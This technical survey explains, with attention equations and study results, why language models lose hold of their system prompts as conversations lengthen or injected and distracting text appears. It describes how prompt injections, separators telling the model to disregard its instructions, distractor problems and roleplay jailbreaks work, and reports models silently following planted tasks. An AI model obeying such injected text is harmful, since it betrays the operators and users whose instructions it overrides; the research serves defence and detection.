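# How adversarial and off-task text draws a language model's attention away from its system prompt

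## System prompts, attention and the instruction hierarchy

A system prompt is text that an operator places at the start of a language model's input to set the model's task and limits. A travel company, for example, might instruct its assistant to discuss only bookings and to reply in English. The rest of the input comes after the system prompt, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any web pages, emails or files that a tool has fetched. Operators need the model to follow the system prompt throughout, but it may stop doing so in a long conversation or when an attacker inserts other instructions later in the input.

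One explanation for these failures is that later text draws attention away from the system prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. It gives each earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights normally add up to 1, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 35 billion parameters, because researchers can only read attention weights in models whose parameters they can download.

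### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat application keeps its messages in a list, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. A small piece of software called the chat template turns this list into what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "a single flat token sequence". Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and which role it has.

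OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, prints an example of a formatted conversation. It begins with a system message, which consists of a start marker, the word "system", a second marker, text that names the model and gives the date, and an end marker. Next come a developer message in the same format, with an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of a weather tool, and a user message asking about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes its reply by continuing from there. The last tokens before a reply are therefore template tokens that no user typed.

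*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens, depending on the template each model saw in training. Some templates lack a role altogether. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compares Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but runs Gemma without a system prompt because Gemma's template has no place for one.

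Inside the model, a role marker is just another token. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user tag is supposed to mark external text that needs a response, and a tool tag is supposed to mark outside content that the model should use but never obey. The usual architecture doesn't enforce these meanings. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a conventional model stores one embedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, so the word "delete" enters the first layer as the same vector whether the operator wrote it or it came from a stranger's web page. The model has to learn in training how to infer from context whether to execute the word or merely process it. The paper contrasts this with other areas of computing, where separating executable from non-executable memory blocks whole classes of attack. *Can LLMs Separate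 Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two.

The provider's software writes the markers, so a web page normally cannot forge one, and the input contains a reliable record of where each passage came from. How the network uses that record depends on training.

### The instruction hierarchy and the attacks on it

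Developers train models to rank instructions by their source and, when two conflict, to follow the one from the more trusted source. This rule is called the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the order as system, user, conversation history and tool. OpenAI uses system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If the system prompt says to answer only in English and the user later asks for French, the model should keep answering in English. The trusted instruction is the one the model is supposed to follow, wherever it appears.

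OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow this rule using examples of conflicting messages, but they don't always follow it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbids the phrase "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. On a scale where 1 is perfect, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780, gpt-oss-20b 0.639 and the closed model o4-mini 0.917.

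The "access granted" request is a prompt injection, text in the model's input that tries to replace its assigned task. It is direct because the user types it. An indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a recipe page, and the page contains a line telling AI systems to reply with a joke instead. The person who wrote that line never talks to the model, and the user may never see it.

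It is hard to solve the problem by stripping instructions out of retrieved text, because the same sentence can be data or an instruction depending on the user's request. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the company and an outsider who emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data to report. But if the user has asked the language model to answer new emails, the question carries an implied instruction that conflicts with the system prompt.

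A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. For example, a user whose model declines to write insults about a colleague might ask for the same lines as dialogue in a play. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, since some jailbreaks work by imitating a system prompt, as Ye and colleagues note. But a jailbreak need not contradict any system prompt. Studies of injections therefore usually track the attention weight on the system prompt or the user's task, while studies of jailbreaks may track the weight on the harmful request itself. A fall in one of these weights is not evidence of a fall in the other.

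Researchers commonly grade detectors of such attacks by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two injected emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary emails 0.6 and 0.1. The injected email has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports values between 0.631 and 0.822 for one detector on Qwen and Gemma models. AUROC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

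### How a head distributes its attention

Current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer passes a vector for every token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head moves information between tokens in its own way. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads in its 8-billion-parameter version and 16,128 in its 405-billion one, by the count of Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

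An attention head multiplies the vector of the input's last token by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies every token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each token. The query, keys and values are lists of numbers. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) metaphorically describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what a position offers, and the value as the information the head collects.

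The head then computes a score s for each token from the query q and that token's key k:

s = q·k / √d

The dot product q·k is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the square root of their dimension d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. A token cannot draw on later tokens, so the head sets their scores to minus infinity.

Next comes the softmax, which turns scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that among n tokens the first gets the weight

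w₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

With three tokens that score 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1. The first token gets 79% of the weight and the other two split the remaining 21%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Adding b to one token's score multiplies its exponential by e^b. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a defence on this property in *Heads of Security*.

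Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. The layer combines these sums from all its heads and adds the result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, so researchers usually measure attention weights at the template tokens just before the reply.

### Attention share, and two ways to lose it

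The attention share of a passage is the sum of a head's weights on its tokens. A simplified case shows what moves it. Suppose a context holds P system-prompt tokens, N ordinary tokens and A injected tokens. Every ordinary token scores 0, every system-prompt token scores b, and every injected token scores a. An ordinary token then contributes e^0 = 1 to the softmax total, and the system prompt's share is

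share = P·e^b / (P·e^b + N + A·e^a)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They are based on P = 200 and b = 2, with A = 30 and a = 4 for the injected text.

| Case | System prompt (P·e^b) | Ordinary text (N) | Injected text (A·e^a) | System prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,478 | 1,800 | 0 | about 45% |
| Longer context | 1,478 | 19,800 | 0 | about 7% |
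| Injected instruction | 1,478 | 1,800 | 1,638 | about 30% |

In the second row, the system prompt loses share because there are more ordinary tokens, although no single one scores any higher. This is attention dilution. To hold its 45% against 19,800 ordinary tokens, the system prompt would need its advantage b to rise from 2 to about 4.4. A trained head might achieve some of that increase, but Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that the gaps between scores are bounded, so attention cannot stay sharp as contexts keep growing.

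In the third row, 30 tokens, about 1.5% of the text, receive a third of the attention weight, as much as 1,638 ordinary tokens would. Researchers call this a distraction effect when particular heads shift their attention from the original instruction to an injected one. Adding ordinary text, by contrast, reduces the weight on the system prompt and the injection by the same factor. The ratio between them therefore stays at 1,478 to 1,638 however long the context becomes, unless their scores or lengths change.

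In real heads, scores vary from token to token, and heads in the same model behave very differently from one another. In the gpt-oss models, layers with full attention alternate with layers that attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In the latter, a system prompt further back than that receives exactly zero attention. It can still affect the reply, because a token in the middle of the context can take up information from the system prompt in one layer and pass it to the last token in a later one. Barbero and colleagues bound the influence of one token on another by a sum over all such paths through the layers, and the attention weight at the final position captures only the last step of each path.

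### Attention sinks

An attention head often gives its largest weight to a token that carries no meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that, beyond its bottom two layers, Llama 2 7B gives heavy weight to the first token whatever the text is about. They called such tokens attention sinks. They attribute the pattern to the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the query. The surplus has to go somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first ones.

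"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the meaning of a text's first few tokens mattered. In the test, Llama 2 13B processed a book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory. With just the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, almost as good, which suggests that the tokens' position mattered rather than their content.

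Larger models tend to put more attention on the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 78% in the 405B version, give it at least 0.8 of their attention on average. They argue that such attention sinks are useful because they let a head do nothing. In one head of Gemma 7B, the first token has the smallest value vector in the example, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the output. The head attends to the first token by default and switches sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found unusually small values at the first token, along with keys that are small but point in a direction that lines up with the queries. Sinks may not be entirely inert, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work in which the sink carries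 global information that shapes the output.

Sinks complicate every figure for attention share. In the earlier example, the system prompt started with 45% of the attention. If we add a first token that absorbs 80% of the head's weight, the system prompt gets 45% of the remaining 20%, or 9% of the total. Counting the first token as part of the system prompt raises that share to 89%. Shilov and colleagues avoid this inflation by classing the first token with the template tokens. Researchers can also leave the sink out and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, which would restore the 45%. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out this calculation. The gpt-oss models need separate treatment because each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator that allows it to attend to no token at all, so the weights on the actual text can add up to less than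 1.

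## How long conversations and off-task text dilute the system prompt

A chatbot can stop following an instruction even when nobody tries to override it. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for every reply to begin with the letter o. The chatbot starts its answer to the first question with "ok", but starts its answer to the second with "Sports". The instruction is still in the context, only a few messages back, and neither question contradicts it.

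Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, called this instruction drift. They proposed that it happens because the system prompt loses attention as the conversation grows, an explanation that later work has confirmed or corrected.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li and colleagues wanted to measure how well a chatbot followed its system prompt at each point in a conversation, without having people read the transcripts. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested. In one example, the agent's system prompt tells it to always reply in French, and the simulated user's tells it to be very happy. The simulated user opens by asking about celebrity culture, and the two talk for eight rounds, each made up of one message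 from each copy.

The researchers then returned to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what the agent would do in London as a tourist, and had the agent answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program. The prompts cover languages, characters, answer formats, memorised facts and multiple-choice replies.

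Across 200 conversations, the chat version of Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its score still fell by 10%. The Llama agent also began to follow the simulated user's system prompt. That prompt never appeared in the agent's input, so the agent must have picked it up from the messages that the other copy of the model wrote under it. Li and colleagues ruled out the simulated user's prompt as the source of the drift by repeating the test with that prompt left empty. Both models date from 2023, so the eight-round result doesn't show how soon a current model would drift.

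### The attention trace in Llama 2 7B

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues recorded the share of attention that went to the system prompt while the agent wrote its replies. Their published trace covers a single attention head, the 11th in the 24th layer of Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply between one reply and the next.

Simple dilution would make attention to the system prompt fall clearly during each reply, but Li and colleagues saw almost no such fall. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, the system prompt has 100 tokens and every message has 200. The system prompt's share of attention is 33% when the agent starts its first reply and 20% when it finishes. It is 14% at the start of the second reply and 11% at the end. The plots leave out the user's messages, so even uniform attention would show a gap between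 one reply and the next.

They offer a geometric explanation. They assume a simplified transformer in which the vectors of the system prompt's tokens all lie within a narrow cone, and the matrices in each head map vectors in the cone to other vectors in the cone. A head's output is a sum of such vectors with positive weights, so the output and the tokens generated from it also stay in the cone, within a small error. The user's tokens can point anywhere, and each one that falls outside widens the cone needed to contain the whole conversation, so the system prompt occupies a smaller part of it. On this account, the user's text, not the model's, causes most of the dilution.

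The explanation fits the trace, but loosely. The simplified model has no feedforward layers or normalisation, and the theorem describes where the vectors lie, while the trace records how much weight a head gives them. One supporting result shows that random user tokens eventually stretch the cone over the whole space, but only once the number of tokens is more than four times the number of dimensions in the vectors. For Llama 2 70B, with 8,192 dimensions, that means over 32,000 tokens, about eight times the model's context length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real user messages are not random vectors, and give a second result for the case where user text merely adds new dimensions.

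The researchers write that they observed only that drift and attention decay occur together, and they treat the causal link as a hypothesis. They also measured the two in different models, drift in the 70B version and attention in the 7B version. Training the 7B model on human feedback raised the system prompt's share of attention, but that share still fell as the conversation went on. If attention decay does cause drift, raising the share should reduce drift, and they built a method called split-softmax to try this.

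### How fast a prompt's influence fades

An attention weight records what a head reads, which may differ from what stays in the model afterwards. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured what stays. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher who ran all the computations on one laptop. Its title refers to the no-hair theorem in physics, which holds that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

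Xiang took two different prompts, such as one beginning "It was raining in Paris today" and another beginning "It was snowing in Paris today", and appended the same passage of human-written text to both. Xiang then ran the model on each and subtracted the vector at a given token in one run from the vector at the same token in the other. Because the appended text is identical, any difference between the two vectors must come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, the two texts would have diverged, and the difference might have reflected the new text rather than what the model retained from the prompts.

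Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. Its size δ after t tokens falls roughly as a power law:

δ(t) ≈ c · t^(−α)

A larger α means faster decay. Between token 100 and token 1,000, the offset shrinks to 10% of its size if α is 1, to 25% if α is 0.6, and to 45% if α is 0.35. An α of 1 is a useful benchmark because it matches the decay under uniform attention. In that case, a prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens receives P/(P + t) of the attention, which falls in proportion to 1/t once t is much larger than P.

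For the main measurements, Xiang used four kinds of prompt pairs, with 100 pairs of each: sentences that differ by one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Xiang followed each pair with eight different Wikipedia passages, and the fitted α describes the part of the offset common to all eight. The models were Qwen 2.5 and the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The table gives α averaged over the four kinds of pairs. An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights.

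| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. Training therefore makes the prompt's effect fade faster. Part of this decay occurs because the offset's direction changes from one continuation to another. When Xiang measured the offset's size regardless of direction, α in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m was somewhat lower, at 0.52 to 0.57.

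The untrained models have learned nothing about language, so a power law in them cannot come from patterns in the training text. Shuffling the sentences of the continuation changed these models' exponents by no more than 0.01.

How much the prompts differ has little effect on how fast the effect of that difference decays. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The larger difference starts from a higher value of c, then fades at nearly the same rate. The difference between paraphrases faded a little more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

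### Direct and relayed influence

Xiang splits the offset into a direct path, which carries what an attention head at the later token reads from the prompt, and a relay path, which carries what the head reads from the tokens in between.

Only the direct path exists in the first layer, because the continuation's tokens enter that layer with identical vectors in both runs. The first layer of an untrained model is therefore a clean test of dilution. Its attention is nearly uniform, so the offset should follow the prompt's share of the tokens, P/(P + t). For the average prompt length of about 26 tokens, that share falls from 76% at token 8 to 2.5% at token 1,016, an average exponent of 0.71. Xiang measured 0.73. The exponent is below 1 only because t is not yet large compared with P at the early tokens, so the share falls more slowly than 1/t there.

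From the second layer on, heads can also read the prompt by relay, from later tokens that carry a trace of it. The number of these tokens grows with the text, so the prompt's influence fades slowly in untrained models. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounts for 73% to 97% of the squared offset at the end of the passage, and it hardly decays in the deepest layers (α = 0.01).

Training changes this early, between steps 128 and 512 of Pythia-160m's 143,000 training steps, or after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of text. Over those steps, α in the 11th layer rises from 0.41 to 0.68. By step 512, the relayed part of the offset decays much faster than before, with α between 0.38 and 0.52, and so does the direct part. Attention sinks cannot have triggered this, because the first token receives at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer measured until step 1,000, when the fast forgetting is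 already well established.

In the deeper layers of the finished model, though, the direct part decays with an α of about 0.4 and the relayed part with about 0.2, while their sum decays with about 0.6. The sum decays faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions late in the passage and partly cancel. Xiang concludes that only the sum is reliable at that stage, so the experiment does not establish which path a finished model loses.

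Attention weights are also a poor proxy for the offset. Xiang found that the weight on the prompt predicts α only around steps 512 to 1,000. Before then, the weight doesn't capture the relayed information. Afterwards, much of it goes to sinks inside the prompt that carry no information specific to the prompt. This is a reason not to read too much into the Llama 2 trace or any other curve of raw attention share.

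### A bound that only applies at enormous lengths

Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually fall to zero, given an unchanging continuation. The proof begins with the attention share. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head assigns from one position. Among n tokens, no single weight can exceed e^Δ/n, so the prompt's share t tokens later is at most

P · e^Δ / (P + t)

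The model normalises its vectors to a fixed length before it computes the scores, so Δ is bounded and the direct path must fade as t grows.

The proof then follows the offset up through the layers. At each layer, the offset at a token is no larger than a sum of three terms: a constant times the offset at that token one layer below, a constant times the average offset over the earlier continuation tokens, and a constant times P/t. The second term is relay. Working through L layers gives

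δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Relay can therefore slow the decay by at most a factor of about ln t for each layer after the first, and the t in the denominator eventually outgrows these factors. Xiang also solves a simplified model with uniform attention exactly and finds the same powers of ln t, so no better proof could remove them. The theorem assumes that the vectors never come close to zero before normalisation, which Xiang checked on the measured texts but did not prove in general.

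In trained models, however, the bound is too loose to limit the prompt's share at any length that Xiang measured. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median Δ is 17 to 18, and e^17 is about 24 million. For a 26-token prompt, the formula gives an upper limit of about 600,000 on the prompt's share after 1,000 tokens, but a share can never exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only after more than 600 million tokens, and Pythia's context holds 2,048. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models.

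The theorem also leaves out models with sliding-window attention, such as gpt-oss, where the number of visible tokens stops growing in some layers.

Even at infinite length, the result applies to two runs with the same text after the prompt. In ordinary use, the model writes that text, and the prompt shapes it. Xiang let models write freely from different prompts, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But it could still detect the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. A model that has begun in French can continue in French from its own earlier output, with little help from the prompt. The test covered only three scenes, and some of the Qwen outputs switched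 language partway. Still, it suggests that an instruction about style or language may outlast one that doesn't affect most replies, such as a rule for handling refund requests.

### Offsetting the dilution with a score bias

The experiments so far show the offset shrinking as the context grows. To test whether dilution is the reason, Xiang cancelled it. As each new token at position q attended to the prompt, Xiang added

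ln((q + 1) / P)

to the score of every prompt token except the first. This multiplies the prompt's part of the softmax total by (q + 1)/P. The context has grown by the same factor since the end of the prompt. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share would therefore stay roughly constant.

Xiang tried the bias at full strength in all heads and then in a version with a separate strength fitted for each head. These are the exponents in the 11th layer of Pythia-160m:

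| Stage of training | No bias | Same bias in all heads | Bias fitted to each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Step 512 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fully trained | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

Early in training, the fitted bias almost stops the decay. At the end of training it overcorrects, and α in the first layer becomes −0.12, so the prompt's influence grows with distance.

Such a large change could produce this result by damaging the model in general, and the fitted version raises perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang therefore ran a control on the fully trained model, applying the uniform bias to an equally long stretch of text at the start of the continuation instead of to the prompt. Perplexity rose by 10%, compared with 16% when the bias was on the prompt, but α in the 11th layer fell only from 0.65 to 0.53, compared with 0.25 when the bias was on the prompt. Some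 fall was expected in the control, because the tokens just after the prompt already carry information from it. The much larger fall with the bias on the prompt makes it hard to attribute the result to general damage.

The test is good evidence that dilution is necessary for the decay in these small models. It is weaker evidence about system prompts, because the test prompts were ordinary sentences that contained no instructions. How clearly a model retains its instructions may not determine whether it follows them.

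### Smooth decay and drops between turns

Xiang presents the decay law as an explanation of the drift that Li and colleagues found. On this account, the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows, whatever the pattern of dialogue. Uniform dilution would make attention to the prompt fall steadily with every new token, but in the Llama 2 trace, the head's attention fell in steps at the turns of the dialogue.

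Both results could hold if it matters who wrote the text, although one of Xiang's checks is evidence against this explanation. Xiang's main experiments used continuations from Wikipedia, which, like a user's message, the model did not write. The smooth decay might therefore correspond to the drops between turns, and the level stretches might occur only in text the model writes itself. But in a preliminary run on the hand-written prompts, model-generated continuations gave an α within 0.1 of the value for human-written ones. If the model's own text caused no decay, α should have been much lower for the model-generated continuations.

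The mismatch more likely arises because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues followed the attention weights of one head, while the offset combines the effect of every head in every layer up to the point of measurement. One head's share can hold steady while the shares of other heads fall. Plotting the offset across the turns of a conversation would settle the matter, but neither study did this. Hong and colleagues offer a third view, that the model's own long-winded replies are a main source of dilution. Their argument assumes that attention gives equal weight to every token in the context, which is not true of real heads.

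Attention to the system prompt doesn't decay smoothly in every model. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decay slows in the longest texts, even in the first layer. Xiang ruled out a statistical artefact, an attention sink specific to one prompt, and the structure of the Wikipedia passages, which left the effect of distance. In the first layer, the attention weight on the prompt follows 1/t on average but swings about 30% above and below it as the text grows. Xiang suspects the cause is how the model encodes positions, but has not shown this.

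These measurements stop at 1.5 billion parameters and about 2,000 tokens. The models whose decay Xiang measured also had no chat training. Xiang notes that attention to the system prompt may well decay at a different rate in a model that has learned from thousands of dialogues to attend to it. The small gain in attention share that Li and colleagues saw after training on human feedback is consistent with this.

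### Off-task text in the input

The decay depends somewhat on the content of the later text. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuation, the prompt's influence faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained models. For the one-word change, α in the last measured layer of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that a coherent passage displaces the prompt by giving those layers something relevant to attend to, and that shuffled text does this less. No experiment has tested this explanation yet.

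In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The system prompt set the main task. The researchers inserted an unrelated problem into the user's message and asked the model to solve it first. These problems included simple arithmetic, logic puzzles, bracket matching, competition programming and questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each came with a malicious instruction about the main task, such as to choose option E on a multiple-choice question whatever the right answer was.

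Zhang and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks. For comparison, they used plain injections, which contain the malicious instruction but no problem to solve. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Redux (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and IFEval (instruction following).

| Model | MMLU-Redux, clean | With coding problem | With plain injection | IFEval, clean | With coding problem | With plain injection |
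|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | below 1 | below 1 | 88.0 | 8.1 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 17.1 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 10.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 23.1 | 15.3 | 83.0 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 85.0 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 43.3 | 15.8 | 26.8 |

The study's summary reports losses of up to 60%, but several are larger. DeepSeek-R1 loses at least 88 points on MMLU-Redux. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust model by a wide margin.

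On MMLU-Redux, the plain injection did about as much damage as the off-task problem, or more, in five of the six models, so the malicious instruction alone could explain most of the loss. IFEval gives stronger evidence that the off-task problem matters, because the coding problem lowered accuracy far more than the plain injection did for every model except Claude. DeepSeek-Llama-8B's accuracy barely changed with the plain injection, but with the coding problem it fell from 56.4% to 10.2%, and the model's average output grew from about 2,100 tokens to 28,700. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so some of its answers may have been cut off. Results on a benchmark of tool use look similar. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 49.8% to 46.2% with the plain injection and to 9.2% with the coding problem.

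All this is compatible with dilution, since tens of thousands of tokens about a programming contest would leave the system prompt with a tiny share of attention if attention were roughly uniform. But the study doesn't test this explanation, because its two metrics, accuracy and the proportion of responses that another model judged to be distracted, measure only behaviour. Length alone also explains some of the findings poorly. Simple arithmetic, which adds only a few dozen tokens to the input, was often as damaging as a competition problem. Zhang and colleagues also report that distractors did the most harm at the end of the prompt, although text of a given length dilutes the system prompt equally wherever it appears, unless the attention head scores it differently there.

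Their attempted remedy supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of models ignoring such distractors, and its accuracy on attacked MMLU-Redux questions rose from about 4.5% to 57.8%, even though the attacked prompts were just as long as before. A model can evidently learn to keep to its task despite the extra text, whether by giving the task more attention or by using the same attention better.

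Users can't always see the distraction. Zhang and colleagues used a model to classify the distracted responses, and in 75% of DeepSeek-R1's, the reasoning followed the planted task but the final answer showed no sign of it.

Off-task text can have an effect even when it contains no instructions. Researchers have found that long stretches of benign reasoning can weaken a model's refusal as its attention moves away from the harmful request.

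## How injected instructions draw attention away from the original task

A prompt injection may be a single sentence, too short to dilute a system prompt by much. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that such a sentence can still shift the attention of certain heads, which they called important heads, to the injected instruction. They named this shift the distraction effect and proposed that it is why models obey injections. Their measurements are much stronger evidence that the shift occurs than that it causes models to obey.

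### Attention from the last input token

Each input in the experiments has two parts, an instruction and the data it applies to. The instruction might be to judge the attitude of a sentence, in which case the data is that sentence. In an attacked input, the data also contains a second instruction, such as an order to print the word "hacked". A few linking words, which Hung and colleagues call the separator, often come before this second instruction.

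Hung and colleagues ran clean and attacked inputs through five open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen2 1.5B, Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. For Gemma 2 9B, they put both in the user's message, separated by a line reading "Text:". They therefore tracked the share of attention going to the system prompt in four models and to part of the user's message in Gemma. The system prompt contained only the task, so the experiments don't cover a long system prompt in which only one rule conflicts with the injection.

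For each head, they measured the attention share of the instruction I at the last input token, written Attn(I) below.

In Llama 3 8B, some heads gave the original instruction much more weight in clean inputs than in attacked ones, especially in the early and middle layers, while other heads barely changed. Hung and colleagues also averaged the weights over the heads in each layer, compared them token by token, and found that the attention had moved to the injected instruction. In one of their examples, the system prompt is an instruction to correct grammar, and the data ends with an injected instruction to label another text as spam or not spam. The important heads attend to the grammar instruction when the input is clean and to the spam instruction when it is attacked.

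An attacked input is also longer than its clean counterpart, so some of the lost attention could be due to dilution across more tokens. Hung and colleagues checked this in Llama 3 by keeping the instruction fixed and varying the length of the data, with and without an injection. Longer data lowered the important heads' attention to the instruction only slightly relative to the increase in length. In these heads, ordinary text seems to score so far below the instruction that adding more of it hardly changes the softmax total, whereas an injected instruction seems to score high enough to draw attention away from the original.

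### More successful injections leave less attention on the instruction

Hung and colleagues compared five kinds of injection. The simplest appends a new instruction to the data. Three others put a separator before the new instruction: special characters that suggest a change of context, a request to disregard the earlier instruction, or a made-up answer that makes the original task look finished. The fifth combines all three separators.

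For each kind of injection, the researchers added up the attention to the original instruction over every head in the model. The instruction received less attention under the kinds that succeeded more often. Because the total includes every head, this result doesn't depend on how the researchers picked out the important ones. But it rests on only five kinds of injection, which also differ in other ways. The combined kind, for instance, has the longest separator and includes an explicit command to drop the original task. Such wording could both lower attention to the instruction and make the model more likely to follow the injection, without the first causing the second. *TopicAttack* (2025) reports that injections succeed more often when they receive more attention relative to the original instruction, but it has the same limitation because it also compares kinds of injection.

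Comparing individual inputs gives better evidence because it can separate injections the model obeyed from ones it ignored. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* does this and finds that Hung and colleagues' attention measure detects successful injections with an AUROC of 0.949 on a Qwen model and 0.887 on a Gemma model. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), successful injections received more attention on average than failed ones in every model that obeyed any injections, but a model that never obeyed also gave the injected text some attention, so a model can evidently attend to an injected instruction without following it.

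### Selecting the important heads

Averaging over all heads can make the loss of attention look tiny. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) examined injections hidden in students' answers that a language model was grading. Averaged over all layers and heads, one injection lowered attention to the grading rubric by about 0.001 and attention to other parts of the input by about 0.0002. The injected text still received more attention than the rubric.

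Hung and colleagues wanted only the heads in which the fall is large compared with the usual variation between inputs. For each head, they computed the mean and standard deviation of Attn(I) over a set of clean inputs, and did the same for a set of attacked inputs. They then calculated

score = (clean mean − k · clean sd) − (attacked mean + k · attacked sd)

and kept the head if the score was above 0. The rule lowers the clean mean by k standard deviations, raises the attacked mean by k standard deviations, and checks whether the clean value is still the higher of the two. Hung and colleagues set k to 4, which is strict. The table applies the rule to three heads with invented numbers.

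| Head | Clean inputs (mean ± sd) | Attacked inputs (mean ± sd) | Clean mean − 4 sd | Attacked mean + 4 sd | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.12 | kept |
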